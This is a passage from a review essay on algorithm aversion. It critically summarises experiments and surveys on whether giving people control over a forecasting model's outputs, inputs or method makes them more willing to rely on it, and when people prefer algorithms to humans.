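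Each participant also saw only one allowance. Someone offered 2 percentiles didn't know that others were offered 10, and may have thought "I can correct it if it's wrong" without working out how much a correction could achieve. In that case, she wanted control because she expected it to improve the forecasts, but was wrong about how much. An experiment could test this by offering the same person several allowances or asking what she expected to gain from each, but Study 2 did neither.

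Dietvorst and colleagues prefer the explanation that people want some say in the result but don't much care how much. This fits the choices well, because a limit of 2 percentiles should then attract nearly as many people as a limit of 10. But it would be a peculiar wish for control, since a person allowed to move a forecast from 60 to 62 hardly controls it. Someone who really disliked being bound by a machine should also object more to a limit of 2 percentiles than to a limit of 10. Perhaps people want to take part in making the forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a limit of 1 percentile, and they acknowledge that fewer people might choose the model under it.

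Two details of the design could also have made people more likely to choose the adjustable model. In Study 1, the option to take the fixed model read "Use only the statistical model's estimated percentiles to determine my bonus". The adjustable option left out "only" and ended with "adjusting them up to 10 percentiles if need be", which could suggest that the model sometimes needs adjusting. In both studies, people who took the fixed model still had to enter 20 forecasts of their own, but these did not affect their pay, as they did with an adjustable model. If people expected this, some may have refused the fixed model just to avoid pointless work.

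The stakes were small for everybody, so even a slight preference for adjusting the forecasts could affect a choice. A participant might give up a few cents just to find out how well she would do alone. At most, then, these choices show that people value control enough for it to sway a decision when little money is at stake.

### After a round of forecasting

People in Studies 1 and 2 made their choices before using the model. The 2015 results suggest that an adjustable model might lose its appeal once people saw how they had done with it. Study 3 tested this with 818 online participants, who each made two rounds of ten forecasts.

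In the first round, the researchers assigned half of the participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, a quarter to adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and a quarter to use them however they liked. Participants rated their satisfaction with the method and then learned their average error and their earnings. For the second round, they could use the model alone, use their own forecasts alone, or adjust the model's forecasts, either by up to 10 percentiles or by as much as they liked, depending on their group.

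People who could adjust the model were more satisfied with their method than people who could not. They were about equally satisfied whether the adjustments were limited or free. They were also slightly more confident that the method had performed well, but the differences in confidence could be due to chance.

In the earlier manuscript, only the people with the fixed model became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning how they had done, although their errors had been slightly smaller than everyone else's. Dietvorst and colleagues took this to mean that a little control makes people more forgiving of errors. They moved the ratings to the supplement in the published version. Participants gave the second set of ratings while looking at two other methods they could use next, so they may have rated the fixed model lower because they had just seen an alternative they liked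 better.

More than 80% of people in every group chose to use the model in some way in the second round, even though all had seen their method make errors. Among those who had adjusted within limits, 53% chose the same option again, compared with 51% of those who had adjusted freely. An adjustable model therefore seems to keep most of its appeal after one round of feedback, and people don't appear to tire of the limits.

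In the second round, 30% of people who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it *without* adjustments, compared with only 12% of those who had started with the fixed model. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that the people who had adjusted the model thought more highly of it relative to themselves, and later ratings of confidence and accuracy are consistent with this. But people with the fixed model only looked at its forecasts in the first round and made none of their own, so they got no feedback on their own forecasting and may have kept thinking the task was easy. The higher figure could come from having had some control, or merely from having tried to forecast and found it hard.

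That 30% had already tried adjusting the model's forecasts and could have kept the right to do so for free. Keeping it would not have obliged them to change any forecasts, so on expected earnings alone it was at least as good as choosing the fixed model. Some may have given it up to avoid the effort, and others because they did not trust themselves to leave the model alone.

People's average errors in the second round depended on the method they chose.

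| Method in the second round | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Model, adjusted by up to 10 percentiles | 17.90 |
| Model alone | 18.20 |
| Model, adjusted freely | 20.25 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.50 |

Forecasts with limited adjustment appear slightly more accurate than the model's alone, but the difference is not statistically significant. Participants moved the forecasts by 5 percentiles on average and ended up about as accurate as if they had left them unchanged, so their good and bad corrections must have roughly cancelled out. Those who adjusted freely moved the forecasts by 7.7 percentiles and did worse.

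Participants picked these methods themselves, and people who insist on their own forecasts may be worse forecasters or just less careful. The evidence comparing limited and free adjustment is better because the researchers randomly split the people who started with the fixed model, offering half of them limited adjustment for the second round and the other half free adjustment. This comparison included everyone in each half, whatever they chose, and the half offered limited adjustment made significantly smaller errors.

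Together with the Study 2 results, this gives organizations a reason to set tight limits, since people accept a tightly limited model about as readily as one they can adjust more, and they do less damage to its forecasts. Dietvorst and colleagues add that the advice may not hold where forecasters have important information that the model lacks. A limit of a few percentiles would then prevent their most important corrections.

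### Adjusting another person's forecasts

If letting people adjust forecasts works by easing a distrust specific to machines, it should increase their use of an algorithm's forecasts more than their use of a human's. Study S5, in the supplement, tested this with 2,014 participants. One group could use a statistical algorithm's forecasts, and the other could use those of a past participant with no special expertise. The researchers told both groups that the forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Half of each group could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and the other half could not change them.

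| Source of the forecasts | Chose them when fixed | Chose them when adjustable |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 46% | 69% |
| Past participant | 21% | 41% |

Letting people adjust the forecasts raised acceptance by 23 percentage points for the algorithm and 20 for the person. The odds of acceptance (the number of people who accept for each one who refuses) rose about 2.6 times in both cases. People are evidently reluctant to commit to anyone else's forecasts if they can't change them, and letting them make small changes reduces this reluctance whether the forecasts come from a human or a machine.

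"Overcoming algorithm aversion" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the effect of letting people override forecasts. These participants weren't averse to algorithms in the looser sense of preferring another person's forecasts. When they couldn't change the forecasts, they were about twice as likely to use the algorithm's as a person's with the same stated accuracy, though most still preferred their own to either.

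The result weakens the idea that people prefer adjustable forecasts because they distrust machines, but it is consistent with more than one other explanation. People may want a say in every decision, or they may overrate their own judgment and expect to improve on any forecast they are given. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that participants expected both the algorithm and the past participant to make mistakes, which would give them the same practical reason to want to correct either one.

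### Replications

Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with 1,040 online participants, using the airline-passenger task from 2015. Of those offered a fixed model, 47% chose to use it, compared with 75% of those who could adjust its rankings by up to 5 places and 77% of those who could overrule it in 10 of 20 cases. The group allowed to overrule the model changed its rankings a good deal and was, on average, no more accurate than the group offered the fixed model.

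The effect also appears in the work of other researchers. For Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2021), in *Creative Drive and Algorithm Aversion*, students at a German university forecast a share price ten times. They could tie their pay to their own forecasts or to those of a "forecasting computer", which they knew had come close enough to earn at least half the maximum payment in 7 out of 10 past cases. Of the 52 students who could not change its forecasts, 44% chose it. Of another 52 who could move each forecast by up to €5, 69% did. (A third group could influence one of the computer's inputs instead, which had a smaller and statistically uncertain effect.)

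Unlike the American participants, these students definitely knew before choosing that they would have to make their own forecasts either way. Those with the adjustable computer changed its forecasts by €2.11 on average, again less than half the amount allowed. Their average error was €13.52, almost the same as the €13.40 of those who used the computer's forecasts unaltered, and well below the €18.28 of students who relied on themselves. The groups were small, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than 25 points.

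For *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues preregistered their replication, publishing their plan before they collected data. Their 280 online participants forecast how many bikes a bike-sharing scheme would rent out in a given hour, using the time, the type of day and the weather. Rentals averaged 190 bikes an hour, and participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by about 80. Of those offered the fixed model, 51.1% chose to use it, compared with 73.9% of those who could adjust its forecasts by up to 50 bikes. This comparison includes only 180 people, because the other 100 could use the forecasts freely and had no choice to make.

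Bohlen and colleagues also tested whether people would accept a model more readily if they could see how it worked. Their model adds up separate contributions from each piece of information, such as temperature or time of day, so each effect can be drawn as its own curve. About half of the participants saw these curves before making their choice. Among those who had to choose, 63.9% of people who had seen the curves took the model, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

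This is limited evidence against transparency. The sample was so small that the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. Participants saw the curves only once, before they knew they would have to choose, and the researchers did not check whether participants had studied them. The curves also described the model in general and did not explain any particular forecast. Still, if people wanted to adjust the model mainly because they couldn't tell what it was doing, showing them the curves would probably have helped more.

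The bicycle experiment also offers some support for an instrumental motive. Of the 280 participants, 68 had a smaller average error than the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its forecasts. Some were probably lucky, since each made only 20 forecasts. But a participant who thought she could improve on the model's forecasts by seeing them first may have been right.

The table compares the experiments by how much people could adjust, relative to the algorithm's average error.

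| Experiment | Largest adjustment | Share of the algorithm's average error | Chose it when fixed | Chose it when adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 1 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 32% | 76% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 10 percentiles | 57% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 5 percentiles | 29% | 47% | 71% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study 2 | 2 percentiles | 11% | 47% | 68% |
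| Dietvorst and colleagues, Study S5 | 5 percentiles | 29% | 46% | 69% |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, airline task | 5 ranks | 116% | 47% | 75% |
| Gubaydullina and colleagues | €5 | 37% | 44% | 69% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 50 bikes | 63% | 51% | 74% |

Apart from the first laboratory study, where unusually few people chose the fixed model, the increases all fall between 21 and 28 points. The adjustments allowed in the airline task were large enough to correct most of the model's errors completely, but the effect was only slightly larger than with adjustments of 2 percentiles. This agrees with Study 2, where allowing larger adjustments made little difference, although the tasks, payments and participants differed too much for a strict comparison.

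Neither of the outside replications tested very small adjustments. Being able to move the forecast by 50 bikes when the model is typically off by 80 could be worth a lot to someone who is good at the task, and so could being able to move it by €5 when each €5 of error costs 30 cents. These experiments confirm that people like being able to adjust an algorithm, but not the more surprising result that an almost worthless adjustment works just as well. That result matters more for deciding whether people want control for its own sake.

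Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024) got a less encouraging result from a different kind of experiment. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, 288 students in Osaka forecast share prices, saw an algorithm's forecast for the same share, and then submitted a final answer. In one task they had to choose either their own first forecast or the algorithm's, and in the other they could submit any number. If more freedom always made people readier to use an algorithm, the students should have relied on it more in the second task.

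Students gave the algorithm less weight on average when they could submit any forecast than when they had to pick one of the two forecasts. This held in all six groups in the experiment, though the difference was sometimes very small. Among students who had a good algorithm and no practice, the average weight of advice was 62% when they had to pick and 52% when they could submit anything. The two tasks used different shares, so Tse and colleagues decline to compare them, and the result is not a failed replication.

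The students in Osaka also faced a different decision from the participants in the other experiments. Even in the stricter task, they saw each forecast before deciding whether to accept it, and could reject the algorithm for one stock and follow it for the next. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to decide whether to commit to a model for 20 forecasts before seeing any of them. The right to override an algorithm may make people much more willing to commit to it in advance without making them follow it more closely once they see its forecasts. There is a hint of this in Study 2, where the right to adjust by 10 percentiles raised the proportion of people choosing the model by 24 percentage points, but the group's final forecasts were not detectably closer to the model's than those of the group that had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all.

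## Does it matter which part of the process people can influence?

In the experiments so far, people influenced an algorithm by changing its forecasts after it had made them. They could also have a say earlier. An admissions officer might have any of three kinds of influence over the model that forecasts how her applicants will do:

- **Output.** She can change a forecast, for example by moving an applicant from the 60th percentile to the 62nd.
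- **Inputs.** She can decide what data the model uses or how much each item counts, for example by giving interviews more weight than test scores.
- **Method.** She can choose the type of model or how analysts train it, for example by picking a linear regression over a decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions.

Some researchers call the first kind "outcome control" and the other two "process control". Comparing them could help show why people want influence. Someone who wants the last word needs influence over the output, since a model can produce a forecast she disagrees with even if she chose its inputs and method. Someone who wants a part in the work should welcome all three kinds. Someone who wants better results should value influence wherever she thinks she can improve the forecasts. The table shows which kinds of influence should make people more willing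 to use an algorithm, depending on what they want.

| What people want | Output | Inputs | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better results | If they think they can spot the model's mistakes | If they think they know which data matter | If they think they can pick a better model |
| A part in the work | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The last word | Yes | No | No |

The first row is the hardest to test because it depends on what people believe about themselves. Anyone who agreed with Dawes that people choose cues well but combine them badly would ask to influence the inputs but not the output.

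But there is also a good reason to want influence over the output. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, recounts an example of Paul Meehl's, in which a statistical model predicts whether people will go to the cinema. However accurate the model usually is, you should overrule it for someone you know has just broken a leg. Reweighting the inputs is no substitute, because it changes the forecasts for everyone. In a linear model,

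change in an applicant's forecast = change in the interview's weight × the applicant's interview score

so an officer who raises the weight of interviews to help one applicant also helps everyone else who interviewed well.

People may prefer to influence the output because they want to make the final decision, or because they expect a few cases in which they know something important that the model doesn't. Participants in most of these experiments saw the same information as the model, so there were no such cases, but they may not have considered this.

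### Choosing the data or the training algorithm

Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, tested all three kinds of influence. They repeated an earlier experiment on outcome control and added conditions in which participants could choose the input factors or the algorithm used to train the model. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites where people do short tasks for money.

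Letting people choose the training algorithm made them more willing to use the model, but letting them change the inputs did not. People who had both process and outcome control were no more willing to use it than people who had only one.

None of the three motives predicts all of these results. If people only wanted the final say, choosing the training algorithm should not have helped, because they still had to accept the model's forecasts. If they wanted any part in the process, changing the inputs should have helped too. A desire for better results would explain the findings if participants thought that the choice of training algorithm mattered a lot and the choice of inputs didn't. That would be an odd belief for most people, who are more likely to have opinions about which facts predict an outcome than about how to train a model.

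People may accept a model more readily when they have picked it from several, whether or not they know how to pick well. Feddersen cites older work in which people who could choose the model were more satisfied and later adjusted less. They may have felt that the model was partly theirs. The choice could also reassure people that they were not stuck with a bad model, which would be an instrumental reason to accept it.

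It is easier to explain why combining the two kinds of control attracted no more people to the model than either did alone. If people wanted better forecasts, the combination should have attracted more of them, because choosing a good method and then correcting its mistakes would give them two chances to improve on the model. The result resembles Dietvorst and colleagues' finding that people want some control but not necessarily more. The two kinds of control may also win over the same people, those who were nearly indifferent between the model and their own forecasts.

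The replication of the earlier experiment only partly succeeded. *The Challenges and Opportunities in Overcoming Algorithm Aversion in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cheng and Chouldechova's earlier account of the work, also discusses how difficult it is to replicate such studies with participants recruited online. Letting people adjust forecasts has raised acceptance in several other experiments, so one mixed result is not a strong reason to doubt the effect. But if even the best-established effect doesn't always appear, failing to find a newer one, such as the effect of changing inputs, is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

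### Choosing how much one input counts

In the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues at Ostfalia University in Germany, a third group of students could influence one of the forecasting computer's inputs. The computer used four factors, one of which was traders' sentiment. Students who chose the computer could set the importance of sentiment once, at one of four levels, and then had to accept the computer's forecasts.

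| What students could influence | Chose the computer | Average error of those who chose it | Average pay of the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23 of 52 (44%) | €13.40 | €9.42 |
| Each forecast, by up to €5 | 36 of 52 (69%) | €13.52 | €9.68 |
| The importance of sentiment, once | 31 of 53 (58%) | €13.30 | €9.60 |

Only the right to adjust forecasts produced a statistically significant rise. Gubaydullina and colleagues conclude that a general opportunity to influence the algorithm is not enough, and that people want control over the results and the final say.

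The data don't really support such a firm conclusion. Influence over the input raised the share choosing the computer by 14 percentage points, but with groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 33. If the true effect is 14 points, an experiment of this size would fail to detect it about two times in three. A four-in-five chance of detecting it would require about 190 students in each group, rather than 52 or 53.

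The researchers also didn't test the two kinds of influence against each other. The gap between them was 11 points, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in four if students liked both equally. The results don't show that the two had different effects, even though only one differed significantly from the fixed computer.

Even if the gap is real, it may not be caused by which part of the process students could influence. Students who could change the output could do so ten times, after seeing each forecast, while those who could change the input chose only once, before any forecasting. The instructions also described sentiment as a medium influence on the share price and the other three factors as strong ones. Gubaydullina and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the students doubt that their influence was worth much. A fairer comparison would let people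 reset an important input before every forecast.

The students who used this right disagreed about how much importance to give sentiment. Eight chose the lowest level, eleven the next, seven the third and five the highest. If they had little idea which level was best, they can't have expected to gain much by choosing one. Their forecasts were only about 10 cents closer to the true price than those of students with the fixed computer, and they earned 11 cents more, a difference too small to be meaningful.

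So if influence over this input did persuade anyone to use the computer, better forecasts were probably not the main reason. The students would have gained far more by accepting the computer's forecasts. Those who relied on themselves earned €8.94 on average, about a euro less than those who used the computer in any of the three groups.

### When the input is a worker's own forecast

A worker can also contribute information that an algorithm doesn't have. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2021) ran a field experiment at a Japanese beverage vending machine company. Workers chose which products to stock in each machine and had a financial incentive to increase sales. On average, they were reluctant to follow advice from an algorithm Kawaguchi had developed, but they became more willing once it used their own forecasts as an input.

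Here the workers influenced an input, and it worked, unlike changing the inputs in Cheng and Chouldechova's experiments. But an online participant deciding which facts a model should use knows nothing about the cases except those facts, while someone who restocks a machine every week may know that the office next to it is about to close. A worker who thinks the algorithm has missed this has a practical reason to trust it more once it includes her forecast.

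Including a worker's forecast also brings the advice closer to what she would have done anyway. Suppose that she expects a machine to sell 60 cans of iced coffee and the algorithm predicts 40. If a new version gives the two forecasts equal weight,

combined forecast = ½ × 60 + ½ × 40 = 50

and the disagreement falls from 20 cans to 10. She might then follow the advice more often simply because it asks less of her. To separate this from the appeal of having contributed, an experimenter could give some workers advice that had moved just as far towards their own views, without telling them that it included their forecasts.

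In this example, changing the input is also much like changing the output. If the worker raises her forecast by 10 cans, the combined forecast rises by 5. She can do this for one product in one machine, whereas a student who sets the importance of sentiment changes the rule for every forecast. Kawaguchi's workers may have welcomed the new version because its forecasts reflected their judgment of particular cases.

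The workers said they ignored the advice mainly because following it meant more work. Kawaguchi also found that they followed the algorithm more at machines with more volatile sales. He did not vary volatility experimentally, so something else about those machines could explain the pattern. But it is consistent with people deferring to an algorithm when they are less sure of their own judgment. A strong wish to keep every decision would not obviously weaken when sales were hard to predict.

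### More detailed influence can be less welcome

If people like having a part in the work, they might be expected to like a larger part even better. Feddersen's experiment gives some reason to doubt this. He asked online participants to adjust sales forecasts for Walmart, the American retailer, using one of three computer interfaces. The first showed only the forecast. The second also showed the components that the algorithm had added up to make it:

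forecast = trend + weekly cycle + yearly cycle + effect of events

The third showed the same components and let people adjust each one separately. This gives people finer control than adjusting the output as a whole, since someone who thinks the algorithm has underestimated a holiday's effect can change that component and leave the trend alone.

Participants were most satisfied with the first interface, which showed them the least about how the algorithm worked. Those who could adjust the components made widely varying changes, which did the most harm overall. Their responses suggested that the extra detail could overwhelm people without training in it.

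Everyone in this experiment could change the forecast in some way, and nobody had to decide whether to commit to the algorithm, so it doesn't show which interface would persuade people who might refuse to use the algorithm. It also changed two things at once for the third group, who had more to understand and more to adjust. But it suggests that taking part takes effort, which may offset some of its appeal. In Bohlen and colleagues' bicycle experiment, too, showing people how the model worked had no detectable effect on whether they used it.

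### How control compares with other interventions

People may accept an algorithm more readily for reasons unrelated to influencing it. In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) pooled 89 effect sizes from 32 experimental studies of ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23. Interventions that changed the context in which the human and the algorithm interact had a larger effect (0.55) than those that focused on the human or the algorithm.

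The second figure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. If people's scores follow a bell curve, a value of 0.55 means the average person who received the intervention was more favourable to the algorithm than about 71% of those who did not.

The figure of 0.55 for "interaction context" isn't an estimate of the effect of control, and it doesn't show that control works best. The approaches that Capogrosso and colleagues call most promising are telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. Neither gives people any influence over the output, the inputs or the method.

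Judek, who also worked on the Ostfalia experiment with Gubaydullina, tested the first of these approaches in *Willingness to Use Algorithms Varies with Social Information*. People forecasting share prices were told how widely earlier participants had adopted an algorithm, and they were more likely to use it if most of the earlier participants had. The information gave them some reason to think that the algorithm was good, or at least that sensible people used it, but it gave them no control.

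The Ostfalia percentages convert, on roughly the same scale as the pooled figures, to an effect of about 0.6 for the right to adjust each forecast and about 0.3 for the choice about sentiment. Both exceed the overall average of 0.23, though they come from one small experiment and are very uncertain. Control over the output seems to be among the stronger ways to make people accept an algorithm, but there is no good evidence that it works better than the best methods that offer no control.

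### Influence that changes almost nothing

The right to influence an algorithm can attract people even when it has almost no practical use. In the study by Dietvorst and colleagues, almost as many people chose the model when they could adjust its forecasts by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10. The choice about sentiment at Ostfalia also had almost no practical use, but its effect was smaller and may have been zero. Perhaps the students discounted it because they knew that sentiment was the weakest factor, although the people offered 2 percentiles also knew exactly how little they could change.

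Gubaydullina and colleagues mention another case, from an article on recommending hotel rooms. People accepted the recommendations more readily when the algorithm added some less suitable rooms and left them to choose than when it offered only rooms that matched their past searches and purchases. This seems to show a taste for choosing, since the extra rooms were not much use to anyone who wanted the best match. Another possible explanation is that travellers can't tell whether a room is a good offer when they see only one kind, and a few worse ones may convince them that it is.

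Burton, Stein and Jensen suggest in a review that even the illusion of freedom to act and decide could reduce algorithm aversion. Gubaydullina and colleagues, who cite the review, propose testing this because an illusion of control would leave the algorithm's forecasts unchanged. In their own experiment, they gave students real influence because they did not want to deceive them.

Whether people would notice that their influence has little or no effect probably depends on which part of the process they can change. Someone who changes a forecast from 60 to 62 can see the new number, though the change may be too small to matter. A setting for the importance of sentiment could have no connection to the algorithm, like an office thermostat that doesn't control the heating, and she would have to try several settings on the same case to find out. The students at Ostfalia set theirs only once. Even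 if they had compared results, errors averaging more than €13 would have hidden the effect of any small change.

An experiment could settle this by giving two groups the same adjustable setting, which would affect the algorithm's forecasts for only one group. Both groups would try it before deciding whether to use the algorithm again. If the group with the disconnected setting lost interest only after discovering that it did nothing, they must have wanted a real effect on the forecasts, though perhaps only a small one. If they never discovered this and kept using the algorithm, that would show that believing they have influence is enough. It wouldn't show whether they valued that influence for its own sake or because they thought it improved the forecasts.

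## When do people prefer the algorithm to a human?

People often prefer an algorithm to another person, though in some surveys large majorities want a human. A wish to decide for themselves gives people no reason to prefer the human, because they give up control whether the algorithm or the other person decides. The same is true of advice, because they make the final decision whoever advises them.

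### Advice labelled as an algorithm's

In most of their weight-of-advice experiments, Logg and colleagues used a very simple algorithm that averages many people's estimates. This let them truthfully attribute the same number either to an algorithm or to people. In the photograph experiment, the advice was 163 pounds, the average guess of 415 earlier participants, and the man weighed 164. In other experiments, people forecast how songs would rank on the next Billboard Hot 100, an American music chart, or how much a stranger would like a potential date. The table gives the average weight of advice.

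| What people estimated | People | "Algorithm" | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Song rankings | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers in the field the materials for the romance experiment and offered a chance of a $100 bonus for accurate predictions. On average, these researchers wrongly predicted that people would give human advice 14 points more weight than algorithmic advice.

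People also preferred the algorithm when they could choose between its advice and another participant's. Of 52 students given this choice, 39 chose the algorithm. That may have been sensible, since a single fellow student has little expertise in estimating strangers' weights.

A further experiment with 671 people shows how much depends on the standard of comparison. Some received the guess of one randomly chosen person, and others received an algorithm's average of 314 people's guesses. If everyone's guesses are about equally good and their errors are independent, a participant should treat her own as just one more guess:

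best weight of advice = number of people behind the advice ÷ (number of people behind the advice + 1)

The best weight was 50% for one person and over 99% for the algorithm. Participants gave the person 24% and the algorithm 34%. They appreciated the algorithm in the sense that they gave it more weight than a person, but they fell 66 points short of the best weight for the algorithm and only 26 points short for the person. There is a decent case for calling this algorithm aversion.

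Logg and colleagues compared 70 professional forecasters who worked in US national security with 301 members of the public recruited online. Both groups estimated a man's weight from a photograph and the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting to leave the European Union before July 2017. The public gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as an algorithm's, while the professionals gave little weight to any advice. Among people who received advice from an algorithm, the professionals made less accurate forecasts than the public.

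The accuracy result rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline. The groups also differed in more than expertise, as 67 of the 70 professionals were men. But the professionals discounted human advice too, so a particular distrust of machines is unlikely to explain why they discounted the algorithm's. They may have thought they knew better, or wanted the forecast to be their own work.

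### Why this is compatible with the error experiments

Participants in Logg and colleagues' advice experiments leaned towards algorithms without having seen how well they had performed. In the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, the participants who turned away from the algorithm had seen its results. Those who had not seen them either preferred the algorithm to the human or were about evenly split. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as evidence of a general distrust of algorithms, when its main finding is about what happens after people see errors.

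The studies also differed in the alternative to the algorithm. Most of the 2015 participants could bet on themselves, while the advice experiments compared an algorithm with other people. This difference seems to matter a good deal, because in Logg and colleagues' airline test, fewer people chose the algorithm over themselves than over a stranger.

The studies also differed in whether they measured how far people moved towards an algorithm's estimate or whether they would let it decide alone. Like the admissions officer, a participant can move 45% of the way towards the estimate and still refuse to let the algorithm decide alone. Few researchers have measured both in the same people, so we have less direct evidence of how much this contributes to the difference in results.

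### Choosing who decides

People who receive advice still make the final decision, but participants in Germann and Merkle's experiment could not invest for themselves. The experiment involved 114 young adults in 12 sessions at the University of Mannheim. In each session, the participant who did best on a test of financial knowledge and numeracy became the fund manager, and the others chose whether to tie their pay to this person or to an investment algorithm.

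The manager and the algorithm each chose six times between a bond that paid €3 and a stock that paid €5 or €1. The stock had either a 70% or a 30% chance of paying the higher amount, and they had to work out which from its results. The investors watched both, then chose again between the manager and the algorithm for the next block of six. They made this choice ten times in all.

When the fees were equal, 56% of investors picked the algorithm at the start, which is not statistically different from half. The share fell to 44% in the fourth and fifth blocks and reached 63% in the last two. Over the experiment, the algorithm earned an average of 58 cents more per block than the managers, on earnings of about €19. Investors responded about equally to the past earnings of each, and they did not abandon the algorithm faster than a manager after a mistake.

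This last result conflicts with the 2015 study in which the alternative was a stranger. Perhaps people forgive an algorithm more easily for a bad investment, since even someone who knew the stock's true odds would pick the worse option 30% of the time. The investors also saw the manager make the same kind of mistakes and could switch back at any block, whereas the 2015 participants made a single choice.

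Germann and Merkle also varied the fees and found that few people preferred either the human or the algorithm strongly enough to pay €1 more for it. When the human cost €1 more than the algorithm, 13% still chose the human at the start. When the algorithm cost €1 more, 15% still chose the algorithm.

People may also prefer an algorithm when the decision is partly a moral one. In Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* (2024), most participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute earnings between two people. Afterwards, they found the algorithm's decisions less satisfying and less fair than the human's, according to the Neuroscience News report *People Prefer AI in Fairness-Related Decisions*. In a forecasting task, Sele and Chugunova found that people chose an algorithm over an equally accurate person 66% of the time.

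The results of an experiment by Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2019), in *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, seem consistent with this, but their participants faced a different choice. The researchers had 550 working Swedes make 25 investment decisions, dividing 100 kronor (about $11) among assets whose returns depended on a coin toss. Participants could then keep their decisions or replace them with an agent's. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to learn about only one kind of agent.

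| Agent on offer | Chose to delegate | Kept their own decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Investment algorithm | 37.9% | 62.1% |
| Finance professional, paid according to the client's results | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| Finance professional, paid a flat fee | 16.9% | 83.1% |

In Holzmeister and colleagues' study, more people delegated decisions to the algorithm than to either professional, but most made their own decisions whichever agent was available. The instructions may have favoured the algorithm, since they described it as programmed to maximize expected profit at whatever level of risk the client chose. Holzmeister and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could make such a clear promise in real life. When asked about their actual behaviour, participants who invested reported delegating less to algorithms than to professionals, perhaps partly because few had ever been offered an algorithm.

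The 62% who kept their own decisions did not necessarily value control. They had already done the work, so delegating would not have saved them any effort. Overconfidence didn't predict who delegated, and Holzmeister and colleagues suggest that some people may value choosing for its own sake. But they measured overconfidence with a numeracy test, and someone can judge her arithmetic realistically while overrating her investments. Trust had a clearer effect. Participants whose trust in investment algorithms was one standard deviation higher were about 17 percentage points more likely to delegate to one. People who don't trust an agent have a reason to keep the decision even if they place no value on control itself.

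Those who did delegate also kept some control, because they set the level of risk the agent would take. To separate the value of control from the value of better results, an experiment has to vary both, as *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) does.

### Surveys in which people want a human

By contrast, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, found that a strong majority in each of six countries preferred a human decision-maker to an algorithm. They asked nationally representative samples to choose between the two in ten situations, most of which involved serious risks.

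Some respondents also read a short description of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, or both. The description of the human increased the majority by 3 percentage points, the description of the algorithm's data reduced it by 11, and the two together reduced it by 8. People who reported good experiences with algorithms tended to prefer the algorithm once they had read about its data, though good experiences may be more common among people who already liked algorithms.

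Two of the same researchers, Sunstein and Reisch (2023), had earlier found in *Do People Like Algorithms?* that the groups they tested were about equally divided between the algorithm and the human, and that a very brief account of the algorithm's data produced a large shift towards the algorithm. They called those findings highly preliminary. The later survey had better samples, but its emphasis on serious risks may have moved people towards the human.

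People can prefer an algorithm to a human in everyday situations. For *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) surveyed consumers about scenarios ranging from a coffee-shop gift certificate to a traffic fine, which they describe in a summary for Brookings, *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. Consumers preferred to have the algorithm decide, and cost, speed and accuracy strongly affected their choices. Someone who learns that an algorithm is faster and makes fewer mistakes has good reasons to choose it, which she would lack if she were only asked to pick "human" or "algorithm".

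The majorities for humans in these surveys are not evidence that people want to make decisions themselves, because respondents weren't offered that choice. They might hope to sway a human by explaining their circumstances, but that is a different kind of influence from having the right to adjust a forecast. Respondents also weren't bound by their choice of decision-maker. The investors in Mannheim were, and few of them would pay much to have a human.

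### What the meta-analyses average together

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, which should help with a literature this divided. The meta-analyses below use Cohen's *d*, which is read the same way as Hedges' *g*. A positive *d* means people responded more favourably to AI than to humans.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people's preference depends on whether they see AI as more capable than a human and whether they think the decision has to be tailored to the individual. When people see AI as more capable and tailoring as unnecessary, they prefer AI (*d* = 0.27). Otherwise they prefer humans (*d* = −0.50). If responses follow a bell curve, the average response to AI is more favourable than about 61% of responses to humans in the first case, and less favourable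 than about 69% in the second.

The supplement by Qin and colleagues splits the second group into three. After removing eight outliers, they found these averages:

| | Little need for tailoring | Greater need for tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| AI seen as more capable | 0.27 (106 effects) | −0.43 (27 effects) |
| AI seen as less capable | −0.47 (92 effects) | −0.36 (181 effects) |

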